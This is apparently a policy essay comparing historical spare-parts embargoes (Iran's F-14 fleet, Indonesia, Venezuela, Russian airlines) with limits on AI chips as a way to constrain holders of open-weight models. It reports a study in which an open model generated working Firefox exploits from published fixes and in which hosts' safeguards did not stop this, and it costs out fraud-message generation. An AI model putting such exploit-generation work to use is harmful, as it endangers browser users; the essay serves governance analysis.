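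#### How much the embargo contributed

By mid-1984, Iran had lost only six F-14s in the war, but the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) estimated that 10 to 15 of the remaining 70, or at most about one in five, were operational. Iran had lost about half of its other American fighters, the F-4 and F-5, yet nearly half of the surviving F-4s and more than a quarter of the surviving F-5s were operational.

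The difference fits the condition that suppliers be few and visible. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2006) points out that many countries flew F-4s and F-5s, so Iran could usually find someone to buy parts from. Only the United States and Iran flew F-14s. The CIA reported that Iran could get tyres and seats fairly easily, but that F-14 parts were almost impossible to get because they came only from the United States. Iran changed the registrations of its military Boeing 707s and 747s to civilian ones and bought parts for them as if they were airliners.

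But the embargo was not the only cause. Air & Space attributes the decline in operational F-14s to intensive flying and a shortage of qualified mechanics, and rejects the common belief that a lack of parts caused it. The CIA blamed a lack of parts, but also described political interference and a feud between pilots and ground crews, some of whom sabotaged aircraft. One F-5 crashed, and several F-14s had to make emergency landings.

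The two explanations overlap, because the United States had withdrawn people as well as parts. American companies had trained many of Iran's mechanics, and some of those mechanics left with the Americans. Iran hired about 120 foreign technicians, but mainly to work on aircraft other than the F-14. An embargo on parts alone would probably have grounded fewer F-14s.

#### Missiles and radar

The F-14's main advantage was the Phoenix, a missile that could hit an aircraft about 100 miles away using the fighter's radar. The missile needed complements of its own, including coolant and thermal batteries. The CIA reported in 1984 that Iran lacked the coolant and could not repair faulty firing and guidance equipment. Iran stopped using the Phoenix in 1986 because it had run out of the batteries, according to Air & Space.

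F-14s without the missile were still useful. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* describes how an F-14 with a working radar could detect distant aircraft and direct other fighters towards them. Iranian pilots told Air & Space that one or two F-14s could make an Iraqi formation turn back. These pilots had an interest in saying so, but American pilots noticed in 1991 that Iraqi aircraft broke off when an F-14's radar came on.

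The radar also became a problem. The War Zone's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026) describes a fleet divided between aircraft with fully working radars and aircraft with weaker ones. Iran developed a replacement for the Phoenix missile, the Fakour-90, and adapted the Hawk, a ground-launched American missile, for the F-14. According to The War Zone, the results of such projects were very mixed. Gunn's *How Iran got the F-14 Tomcat and kept it flying for decades* (2026) reports that by the 2010s many F-14s were doing training or limited duties, or sitting on the ground. A count of flyable aircraft therefore understates how much capability the fleet had lost.

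#### The Iran–Contra sales and the hostages

The United States tried twice to exchange military supplies for hostages. In October 1980, Carter offered to release equipment that Iran had already paid for if it freed the embassy staff. Iran freed them the following January under an agreement that dealt mainly with frozen money and legal claims, and the United States kept the equipment.

In the second attempt, which was secret, the Reagan administration and Israel sent Iran 2,004 TOW anti-tank missiles, 18 Hawk missiles and more than 200 Hawk spare parts between August 1985 and November 1986, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Iran-Contra Affairs*. American officials used some of the profits to fund the Contras, a rebel movement in Nicaragua. Iran Watch's *Department of Defense's Transfer of Arms to the Central Intelligence Agency* (1987), a report to Congress, counts 3,976 Hawk parts, perhaps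 because it counts individual pieces while the encyclopaedia counts types. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Sale to Iran Depleted Spare Parts* reported that the sale used up American stocks of 15 kinds of part.

Neither account lists any parts for the F-14, so the sales probably did little for the fleet directly. They show more about trading supplies for political concessions. Iran needed American supplies badly enough to negotiate with a government it denounced, and three American hostages in Lebanon went free. But kidnappers took three more Americans during the same period. A supplier that trades embargoed goods for concessions also weakens its own embargo and gives the other side a reason to create something new to trade, such as more hostages.

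#### Local manufacture and smuggling

Iran also tried to make its own parts, but in 1984 the CIA reported that a project to make engine parts for the F-4 had had little success. The government later ran a large self-sufficiency programme that produced some important components. The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) reports that Iranian companies still struggled to make all the specialised parts the F-14 needed, so the government paid middlemen to smuggle them.

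American prosecutors uncovered some of this trade. In 1985 police arrested eight people in an investigation into parts stolen from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In 1998 Parviz Lavi, an Iranian-born American, received a five-year sentence for trying to send engine parts to Iran through the Netherlands. Investigators also found that Multicore, a company in California, had made 399 payments to military parts brokers, totalling $2.26 million, an average of less than $6,000 each. Small orders from ordinary-looking companies are difficult to spot. In 2003 undercover agents in Florida arrested a man who had offered to buy $800,000 of F-14 parts from them.

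These cases include only smugglers who were caught, so nobody can use them to estimate the total. A smuggled part works as well as a legal one because it doesn't need continuing approval from its maker, unlike the chips discussed in a later section, which need renewed permission.

#### The Pentagon's surplus sales

Parts also leaked from the Pentagon itself. Federal agents confiscated Multicore's parts and sent them to the Pentagon's surplus office, which sold them in 2005 to another company, allegedly Iranian. The Associated Press revealed the sale in January 2007, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran Receives Smuggled Surplus F-14 Parts* describes it.

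In 2006 an undercover GAO investigator bought F-14 microcircuits that should not have been for sale. GAO's *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007) adds that nearly 80 people had bought more than 2,500 sensitive items of various kinds in about eight months. How much reached Iran is unclear. The best-supported case involves Chinook helicopter engine parts, which customs agents said had arrived in Iran, according to China Daily's *Iran gets army gear in Pentagon sale* (2007).

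The Pentagon stopped selling F-14 parts in January 2007, but in February it sold about 1,400 more items that fit the plane through its website, because staff had not properly updated an automated list. In *GAO Report Recognizes DLA's Excess Property Program Improvements* (DVIDS, 2007), the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages surplus, called the items general hardware that also fit other aircraft and said it had recovered all but two. GAO was less confident about the recovery, because some customers denied receiving the items.

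The retired aircraft were a much larger potential source of parts. The Navy stopped flying F-14s in 2006 and would normally have kept some in the Arizona desert for emergencies. Instead, the Pentagon paid contractors to shred many of the roughly 150 retired aircraft. In 2007 federal agents seized three F-14s from museums and one from a television producer, on the grounds that nobody had properly removed the useful parts. A law signed in 2008 banned trade in F-14 components.

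Shredding the aircraft was probably more effective than pursuing smugglers, because it permanently removed parts that Iran might have bought. But by then the embargo was 27 years old, and Iran needed parts for only a small fleet. Investigators were still looking into attempted shipments in 2014.

#### How many could fly

Estimates of the size of Iran's F-14 fleet depend on which aircraft observers count as operational. The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026) distinguishes fully capable aircraft, whose weapons, fire control and navigation all work, from partly capable ones that are mostly suitable for training. Other observers count any aircraft that can take off.

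Even the number of surviving aircraft is uncertain. In June 2025 the newsletter Trench Art put it at roughly four dozen, while The Aviationist estimated that Iran had no more than 30. *Iranian F-14 'Persian Tomcats' Obliterated In Israeli Airstrike* (Rogoway, 2025) found that recent estimates of how many could fly varied enormously. Of these sources, the CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), a satellite study from the fourth year of the war with Iraq, explains its method most carefully.

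| Date | Estimate | Source | Basis or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | About 30 of 76 | CIA, September 1984 | Assumes that 40% were ready |
| End of 1983 | 14–20 | CIA, March 1984 | Satellite images of aircraft judged able to fly |
| Mid-1984 | 10–15 of 70 | CIA, September 1984 | Intelligence assessment |
| 1984 | 40 | Air & Space | May include aircraft under repair |
| 1986 | 25 | Air & Space | Same difficulty |
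| 2018 | About 24, plus 16 partly ready | The Aviationist | Estimate made during an air show |
| 2019 | About 24 | The National Interest, citing Flight Global | Aircraft in service, not necessarily flyable |
| June 2025 | From a handful to about 25 | Rogoway | Range of published estimates |
| June 2025 | About 12 | Trench Art | Aircraft usually active at one time |
| Early 2026 | About 10 | Tom Cooper, in Michigan Public | One specialist's judgement |

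The two figures for 1984 are hard to reconcile. Forty operational aircraft would have been 57% of the fleet, almost the rate that the US Navy achieved with its F-14As in 1993. Iran was unlikely to match that during a war and without American support. Air & Space also reports that about 40% of the fleet was combat-ready on average, which would be 28 aircraft in 1984. The CIA may have counted too few aircraft, because it saw no activity around the shelters in its satellite study and assumed that the fighters inside did not fly.

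The CIA also noticed that the number of operational aircraft had risen slightly in late 1983, although it had expected a fall. It suggested that Iran had become better at stripping derelict aircraft for parts or was flying more aircraft with broken equipment. Either would have made the shortage look milder than it was.

Most estimates of Iran's flyable F-14s fall between 10 and 30, with no clear downward trend between 1984 and 2019. That is roughly what one would expect if Iran grounded part of the fleet early, stripped those aircraft for parts, and flew the rest sparingly. Iran also used its F-14s mainly to guard cities and oil terminals, which a few aircraft on alert could do.

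#### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed the fleet after the embargo had failed to ground it. On 16 June 2025, its military released footage of two F-14s exploding at an airport in Tehran. Rogoway recognised them as aircraft that had been sitting outside for years and could not fly. Five days later the military released footage of strikes on three more.

In March 2026, during a larger American and Israeli campaign, Israel struck the fleet's main base at Isfahan. According to The War Zone, satellite pictures from 9 March show two destroyed F-14s and probably a third, along with at least ten other aircraft, apparently Chinese-made F-7s. The Space Review counts at least eight destroyed F-14s in pictures from the same date. The lower count seems safer because The War Zone compared each position with an image from 22 February and found that two of the five F-14s visible then had since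 moved.

It is unknown whether Israel destroyed the last flyable F-14s. Nobody has shown that the ones it hit could fly, and Cooper, an Austrian specialist on Middle Eastern air forces, told Michigan Public that some of the targets were wooden decoys. Other F-14s may have been inside the shelters that Israel bombed, or at another base. Iran probably no longer has a useful F-14 force, but the evidence does not rule out a few survivors. Even if none survived, the fleet lasted more than 46 years after Carter's sanctions and nearly 20 years after the US Navy retired its own F-14s.

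### Indonesia and Venezuela

Indonesia and Venezuela both had American F-16s, which are more common than F-14s. More than 20 countries fly F-16s, so many air forces and companies hold parts. But buyers of American weapons promise not to transfer them without US consent, which makes it difficult to sell parts openly to an embargoed country.

In September 1999, Indonesian soldiers and the militias they supported attacked civilians in East Timor after it voted for independence. President Bill Clinton suspended military cooperation and then arms sales. On 12 September, within days of the first suspension, Indonesia agreed to admit an international peacekeeping force. A shortage of spare parts could not have caused this decision, because no aircraft would have run short so quickly. The threat to Indonesia's international loans, during a severe economic crisis, probably mattered more than the military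 measures.

The embargo later reduced flying. According to press reports from the period, usually fewer than half of Indonesia's ten F-16s and only about a third of its 24 C-130 transports could fly. These figures are rough, and the financial crisis had also cut the air force's budget. The shortage of transports mattered most after the tsunami of December 2004, when Indonesia needed them to carry food and medicine to Aceh. The United States then helped to supply C-130 parts. A transport needs much the same parts whether it carries soldiers or food, so the embargo had affected harmless uses along with harmful ones.

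Congress had also wanted Indonesia to punish officers responsible for the violence in East Timor, but the embargo achieved very little on this. Indonesian courts convicted a few officers, but none of the convictions survived appeal. The United States lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2005 anyway, largely because it wanted Indonesia's help against terrorism. By then Indonesia had begun to buy from Russia. The first four Sukhoi fighters arrived in 2003, and Indonesia agreed to pay for them partly in palm oil.

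Venezuela bought 24 F-16s from the United States in the early 1980s. By 2005 President Hugo Chávez had accused Washington of withholding parts and had threatened to give the aircraft to Cuba or China. In 2006 the United States banned arms sales to Venezuela, accusing it of failing to cooperate against terrorism.

Chávez made no concession. That summer he agreed to buy 24 Su-30 fighters from Russia, and Venezuela soon had a stronger air force, although it depended on a different supplier. Replacing aircraft is expensive, but Venezuela had oil money and Russia was willing to sell. Iran, by contrast, had no supplier of comparable fighters during its war with Iraq, so its F-14s were worth the trouble of keeping.

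Venezuela publishes no reliable readiness figures, and outside estimates for recent years range from about three flyable F-16s to most of the 18 or so that survive. According to American officials, two flew close to the US destroyer Jason Dunham in the Caribbean in September 2025, 19 years after the ban. Two working aircraft were enough for a political gesture, just as a few F-14s had been enough to guard an oil terminal.

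### Russia's Western-built airliners

A ban on parts did not stop Russia's airlines from flying, although airlines should be easier to disable than air forces because they need most of their aircraft to fly every day. After Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, Western governments banned sales of aircraft parts and maintenance to Russian airlines, which were flying more than 500 aircraft leased from foreign companies. Russia kept most of these aircraft and put them on its own register. In August 2022 Reuters reported that airlines had begun to strip some aircraft for parts, and a year later it found customs records of at least $1.2 billion in parts reaching Russian carriers, often through intermediaries in countries that had not joined the ban. Passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, partly because many foreign routes had closed, but returned to about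 the 2021 level in 2024. The Russian government did not end the war to regain access to parts. The ban worked better against the Airbus A320neo family. In late 2024 the Russian press reported that about half of these aircraft were grounded, many because of faults in their American-made engines. Few companies can overhaul these newer engines, whereas used parts for older Airbus and Boeing models are available all over the world, so the airlines flew their older aircraft more.

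## How much computing a copy of an AI model needs

Iran's F-14s needed thousands of parts that only the United States could supply. A copy of an AI model needs one main complement, a computer with enough fast memory, which shops, cloud companies and universities all have. Whether a shortage of AI chips could affect a holder depends on how much memory the copy takes up and how many hours of computing the holder wants from it.

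### The memory rule

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer keeps all of the weights in memory that its processor can read quickly. Gaming cards and AI chips carry this memory next to the processor. The weights take up roughly

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because a byte contains eight bits.

A model with 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs about 16 GB of memory. It fits on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top-of-the-range gaming card with 32 GB. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters needs about 1,050 GB at 8 bits. NVIDIA's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 GB, so eight of them, with 1,128 GB in total, can just hold the model. At 4 bits the model needs 525 GB, and four chips are enough.

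Inference also needs working memory, which has to fit in the space left over. Models process text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For every token in a conversation, the computer stores some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, these results are 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At 2 bytes each, that is about 0.26 MB per token, so the 16 GB left on the gaming card can hold roughly 60,000 tokens. One person could use all of it for a very long document, or eight people could each hold a conversation of about 7,500 tokens.

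#### Storing weights in fewer bits

Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 values. Anyone who has the weights can round them to fewer bits afterwards, a process called quantisation. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow only 16. To reduce the rounding error at four bits, the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each, so a block of tiny weights gets finer steps than a block of large ones.

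The loss of quality is often small. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the French developer Mistral AI's description of a 4-bit model, reports performance similar to the 8-bit version, with a drop on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory requirement by three-quarters. A regulator estimating what hardware a model needs should therefore look at the smallest version that works well, which may not be the one the developer published.

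Quantisation also keeps old chips useful. According to vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM serving program, the 4-bit version works on NVIDIA's older A100 and H100 chips about as fast as the 8-bit version. NVIDIA introduced the A100 in 2020, more than five years before Mistral released the model.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2.6*, a model description by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, lists 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The model selects 8 of its 384 experts for each token, plus one more that it uses for every token.

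The computer has to keep the other experts in memory too, because the next token may need them. A model's memory use therefore depends on its total parameters, while the arithmetic for each token depends on its active parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 needs about 500 GB, 31 times as much memory as the 32-billion-parameter model, but about the same amount of arithmetic per token.

This makes it possible to run a very large model slowly without any AI chips. A processor reads the active weights, about 16 GB in this case, once for every token it generates. An ordinary server can hold 500 GB in standard memory, which is slower than the memory on an AI chip. If the server reads 400 GB per second, it can generate at most 25 tokens per second. A third of that speed is still faster than most people read.

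#### Comparison with published models

The table applies the rule to open-weight models of different sizes. All but Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, came out in 2026.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | 8-bit weights (GB) | 4-bit weights (GB) | Fewest H200s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 31 | 31 | 16 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 6 | 119 | 60 | 1 |
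| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 41 | 675 | 338 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 500 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 10 |

The hardware advice in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* fits the rule. The company recommends one machine with H200s or newer B200s for the 8-bit version, and one with H100s or A100s for the 4-bit version. A typical machine has eight chips, so one with 80 GB H100s holds 640 GB, which is too little for the 8-bit version's 675 GB of weights but more than enough for the 4-bit version's 338 GB.

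The rule somewhat underestimates the memory Kimi K3 needs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, puts the actual figure at about 1,560 GB. The scaling factors probably account for about 90 GB of the difference, and Kimi K3 may store some parts at higher precision. The model therefore needs at least twelve H200s, more than the eight in a standard machine.

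Few individuals own anything like that. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing and technical skill that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which publishes the GLM series of open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The memory figures support the computing part of their argument, at least for holders who want to use their own machines.

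Skill looks like a weaker barrier. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that two Austrian universities built for humanities researchers. It has 18 H200 chips, and each of its largest models fills an eight-chip machine. Its team amounts to about 1.5 full-time staff and uses only free software. A small criminal group could probably find someone with the same skills.

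A smaller budget still buys a good model. The Austrian system runs a quantised small model on a single 48 GB card. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* mentions a 4-bit version of Mistral Small 4, which would fit on one 96 GB workstation card. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn suggests $5,000 to $15,000 for hardware that can run one of the cheaper, faster models close to the frontier. That is a rough figure from a personal blog, but in line with the price of such cards.

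### Running one copy or thousands

Storing a model takes no special hardware, since even Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary 2 TB drive. Running one copy takes the amount of memory listed in the table. Serving many users, or running many agents, also takes a lot of processing power.

People measure this in tokens per second. The RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 GB from its memory each second, so with a 16 GB model it can write at most about 110 tokens per second for one user. The processor is idle for much of that time because the weights are still being read from memory. Serving software uses this time to handle many conversations together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to calculate the next token of every conversation. This can make total output many times higher on the same hardware, until the chip runs out of processing power or working memory.

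A company with many customers therefore gets much more output from a chip than a hobbyist with one conversation does. This is why a host can sell access to a large model for far less than a customer would pay to run it alone.

Suppose that an eight-chip machine writes 10,000 tokens per second across all its conversations, and that an agent working without a break uses 50 tokens per second. The machine can then run 200 agents at once. Running 100,000 agents would take 500 machines, or 4,000 chips, and about 5 megawatts of electricity before cooling, enough for several thousand American homes. The actual speed varies greatly with the model, the chips and the length of the conversations, but the number of chips needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. A chip shortage could therefore prevent someone with a copy of the model from running 100,000 agents, but not from running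 one.

### Ord's argument that open weights could matter less

This limit would affect more holders if each task took more computing. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, examined that possibility in early 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord 2025). Unnamed employees of leading AI companies had told reporters that much larger training runs were producing only modest gains. But OpenAI had just shown that its o1 model did better on hard mathematics when it generated more reasoning before answering, which uses more computing during inference.

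A developer pays for training once, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits without paying for it. Inference costs money every time someone uses the model. If most new capability came from longer inference, Ord argues, a person who downloaded a model would still have to pay most of the cost of using it. Open weights would then be less useful to ordinary users and less dangerous in the hands of criminals, and stealing a company's private weights would be less worthwhile.

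Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training. A model that uses 100 times as much inference would perform like one with about 25 times as much training, but the same chips could run only 1% as many copies of it. The fivefold figure is uncertain, and estimates in the research Ord cites range from threefold to tenfold.

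#### When the argument fails

Ord presents this as one of two scenarios. In the other, developers use the extra inference during training. They let a model reason at great length, then train a new model to produce equally good answers more directly. The developer again does the extra computing, and whoever downloads the new model gets the improvement with much less computing.

Something like this had already happened when the essay appeared. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and trained it on the output of its own much larger R1. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 47% for an Alibaba model of the same size from four months earlier. A holder needed no more memory to run the better model, but it generated longer reasoning, so part of the improvement still came from extra inference.

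Even in the scenario that favours Ord's conclusion, the need for extra inference limits some users more than others. He points out that extra inference helps most with long tasks and with tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that a user can apply 1,000 times the normal amount to one hard problem without using more on anything else. A hospital that uses a model for every patient would need the extra computing thousands of times a day, while someone planning a single attack would need it only once. The argument is therefore more reassuring about a state or company that wants to use a model everywhere than about a criminal who needs one good result.

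Ord also noted that many methods available in early 2025 stopped improving beyond a certain amount of inference, though he expected developers to keep raising that limit.

Open-weight developers have since followed Ord's scenario only partly. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports Moonshot's view that open models had been improving mainly through longer reasoning while their size stayed near 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large. Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) reports that the company published the full weights on 27 July 2026. Larger models and longer reasoning both make the best open model more expensive to run, so Ord's conclusion on this point has held up even though size began to grow again.

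### How quickly older performance becomes cheap

The main evidence on the other side is that relatively cheap hardware can soon run models as good as the best ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models running on a single gaming card, an RTX 5090 that then cost less than $2,500, could match the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, almost the same as the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

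Epoch warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. In Epoch's data, the delay also depends heavily on which benchmark is used. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, was level with a Claude model from five months earlier in a ranking based on users' votes. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 43%, about the same as a version of GPT-4 from 16 months earlier.

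Epoch doesn't appear to have repeated the gaming-card comparison since. Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need far more than one card.

| Published | Comparison | Open models behind by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
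| July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The May figure comes from Epoch AI's index of general capability and is an average for models released since January 2026. The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. AISI, its British counterpart, measured a wider gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. These bodies use different tests, so differences of a month or two between their results mean little.

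In 2025 the delay for gaming cards was 3 to 9 months longer than the delay for open models of any size. If that is still true, a model running on a gaming card in mid-2026 could match the frontier of roughly 7 to 13 months before. This estimate could be too low because the best open models have grown much larger than the ones that fit on a card. Google released a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in April 2026, but Epoch's May table listed it without a score.

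#### The falling price of a given level

Most people rent computing or pay a host, so price matters more to them than memory. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running several benchmarks on many models, using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. The price of achieving a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, though the rate ranged from 1.7-fold a year at the lowest level of performance to 31-fold at the highest.

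Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of this. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold annual improvement to better models and software. Semgrep's August 2026 test, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, similarly found that GLM-5.3, an open model, detected flaws in code about as well as an earlier Claude model for a seventh of the price. Semgrep sells tools for finding such flaws, and it was still investigating how much the model's results varied.

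Gundlach and colleagues also found, in support of Ord, that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period, because users spent the savings on better performance by moving to larger models that generated more reasoning.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose a new capability takes 100 times as much inference as earlier ones did. If the price falls tenfold a year, the new capability would take two years to become as cheap as the earlier ones were. If the price falls fivefold a year, it would take almost three. Heavier inference therefore gives governments more time before a capability becomes cheap, but not permanent protection.

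Much of the fall in price comes from people replacing one model with a newer, more efficient one. A copy downloaded two years ago becomes cheaper to run only when chips or serving software improve. If developers stopped releasing open weights, holders of the legacy stock would lose their largest source of savings but keep every capability they already had.

### What a harmful act costs in computing

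*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), published by Epoch AI researchers in October, gives one of the few direct measurements of what an attack with an open-weight model costs. The researchers tested whether GLM 5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded against all six versions they tried, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. They allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

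The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Counting early experiments and building a test environment, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or at least $17,000 per successful attack. A first-time attacker would face some of that cost, but could spread it over many later attacks or share the results with others. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Google Chrome, all of which failed, though they caution that a stronger open model or better instructions might succeed. The most recent Firefox attacks relied on an extra flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it, so future attempts on Firefox may cost more.

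A few months earlier, most open models could not do this kind of work, and it was difficult for closed ones. In March 2026 Anthropic spent about $4,000 having its Opus 4.6 model try several hundred times to turn a browser flaw into an attack. Two attempts succeeded, or about $2,000 per success, in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections. The two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but GLM 5.3 did a harder job for less money.

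The researchers paid hosts for access to GLM 5.3, so they didn't need to own any chips. The hosts' safeguards, discussed in a later section, didn't stop them. If renting an H200 costs $3 an hour, $1,000 buys about 330 hours on one chip, or 42 hours on an eight-chip machine. An attacker running the model alone on such a machine might need longer, because a host shares each chip among many customers.

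The next table compares this with a much smaller use and a much larger one. It is based on an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second for a gaming card and the earlier figure of 200 agents per machine.

| Use | Computing time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One fraudulent message of 500 tokens | 10 seconds | 1 gaming card |
| One Firefox attack | About 330 chip-hours | 8 H200s for 42 hours |
| 100,000 agents for a year | About 35 million chip-hours | 4,000 H200s |

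At that speed, one gaming card could write more than 8,000 fraudulent messages a day with a few dollars' worth of electricity. No realistic limit on computing would affect this. A Firefox attack takes far more computing, but still very little by the standards of ordinary business. A company that runs one eight-chip machine all year uses about 70,000 chip-hours, enough for 210 such attacks.

A higher price wouldn't deter many attackers either. If a shortage of chips made computing ten times as expensive, the attack would cost $10,000, which a criminal group could recover from a few victims. The company's bill for its machine would rise from about $210,000 a year to $2.1 million. If the price of a given level of performance kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the cost of the attack would fall back to $1,000 to $2,000 within a year.

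Rationing computing has the same weakness as rationing ammunition, where one box of cartridges is enough for several shootings. If a government limited every unlicensed customer to 1,000 chip-hours a month, a customer could still carry out three Firefox attacks a month, but a small company could run its eight-chip machine for only about five days a month. The limit would also prevent anyone without a licence from running 100,000 agents, which takes nearly 3 million chip-hours a month, unless they had their own data centre or thousands of false accounts.

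## Restricting AI chips

Unlike ammunition, AI chips can be used repeatedly, so the chips already sold are a legacy stock too. Owners need new ones only to replace those that fail or to run more copies of a model at once.

### The size of the stock

NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates their sales from financial reports and press coverage. Because the chips differ greatly in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of NVIDIA's H100. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

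By the end of 2025 these companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled in a year. Probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because buyers need a few months to install new chips. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the total sold would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

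Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this computing power in late 2025, so inspectors could find most of it by visiting a few companies. The other 29% was still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and that excludes gaming cards. Nobody seems to publish how many cards have enough memory to run a good model. Manufacturers ship more than 30 million desktop graphics cards a year. If one in 20 can hold a 32-billion-parameter model, that adds 1.5 million a year, many in private homes.

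### How long the chips last

Cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over four to six years in their accounts, according to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm. The hardware often works for longer, and owners move older chips from training to less demanding work that still earns money. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server containing A100s, which date from 2020. The essay *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old chips running at full capacity. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last.

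Independent evidence is older. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed six years of records for 18,688 graphics processors at an American government laboratory. They found reliability depended on how well the processors shed heat. Engineers had to rework the processors' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once, so a long life can require spare parts and skilled repair.

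Meta's Llama 3 training run suggests a high failure rate for AI chips. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted training 220 times, a rate of about 9 interruptions per 100 chips a year. Many of the affected chips probably worked again after a restart or repair.

The next table assumes that all sales stop when the stock reaches 50 million H100-equivalents and that a fixed share then fails permanently each year.

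| Permanent failures per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 million | 30 million | 18 million |
| 9% | 31 million | 19 million | 8 million |
| 20% | 16 million | 5 million | 0.6 million |

Chips may fail faster as they age, so the 20-year figures are the least reliable. But even 0.6 million H100-equivalents would be more than 100 times what 100,000 agents need. People could keep running today's models for decades if they could get a few surviving chips.

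A halt in sales would affect large users much sooner, because they depend on a growing stock of chips. A company that wanted to run ten times as many agents would have to outbid other users for existing chips. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026, most likely because of OpenAI and Anthropic. The same increase would add only $300 to the cost of a $1,000 Firefox attack.

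### Export controls on new chips

The United States restricts which countries may buy advanced chips. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to send the most powerful ones to China. The first version of the rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA then made versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, and sold about 240,000 of them, by Epoch AI's estimates. The department extended the rule to these chips in October 2023.

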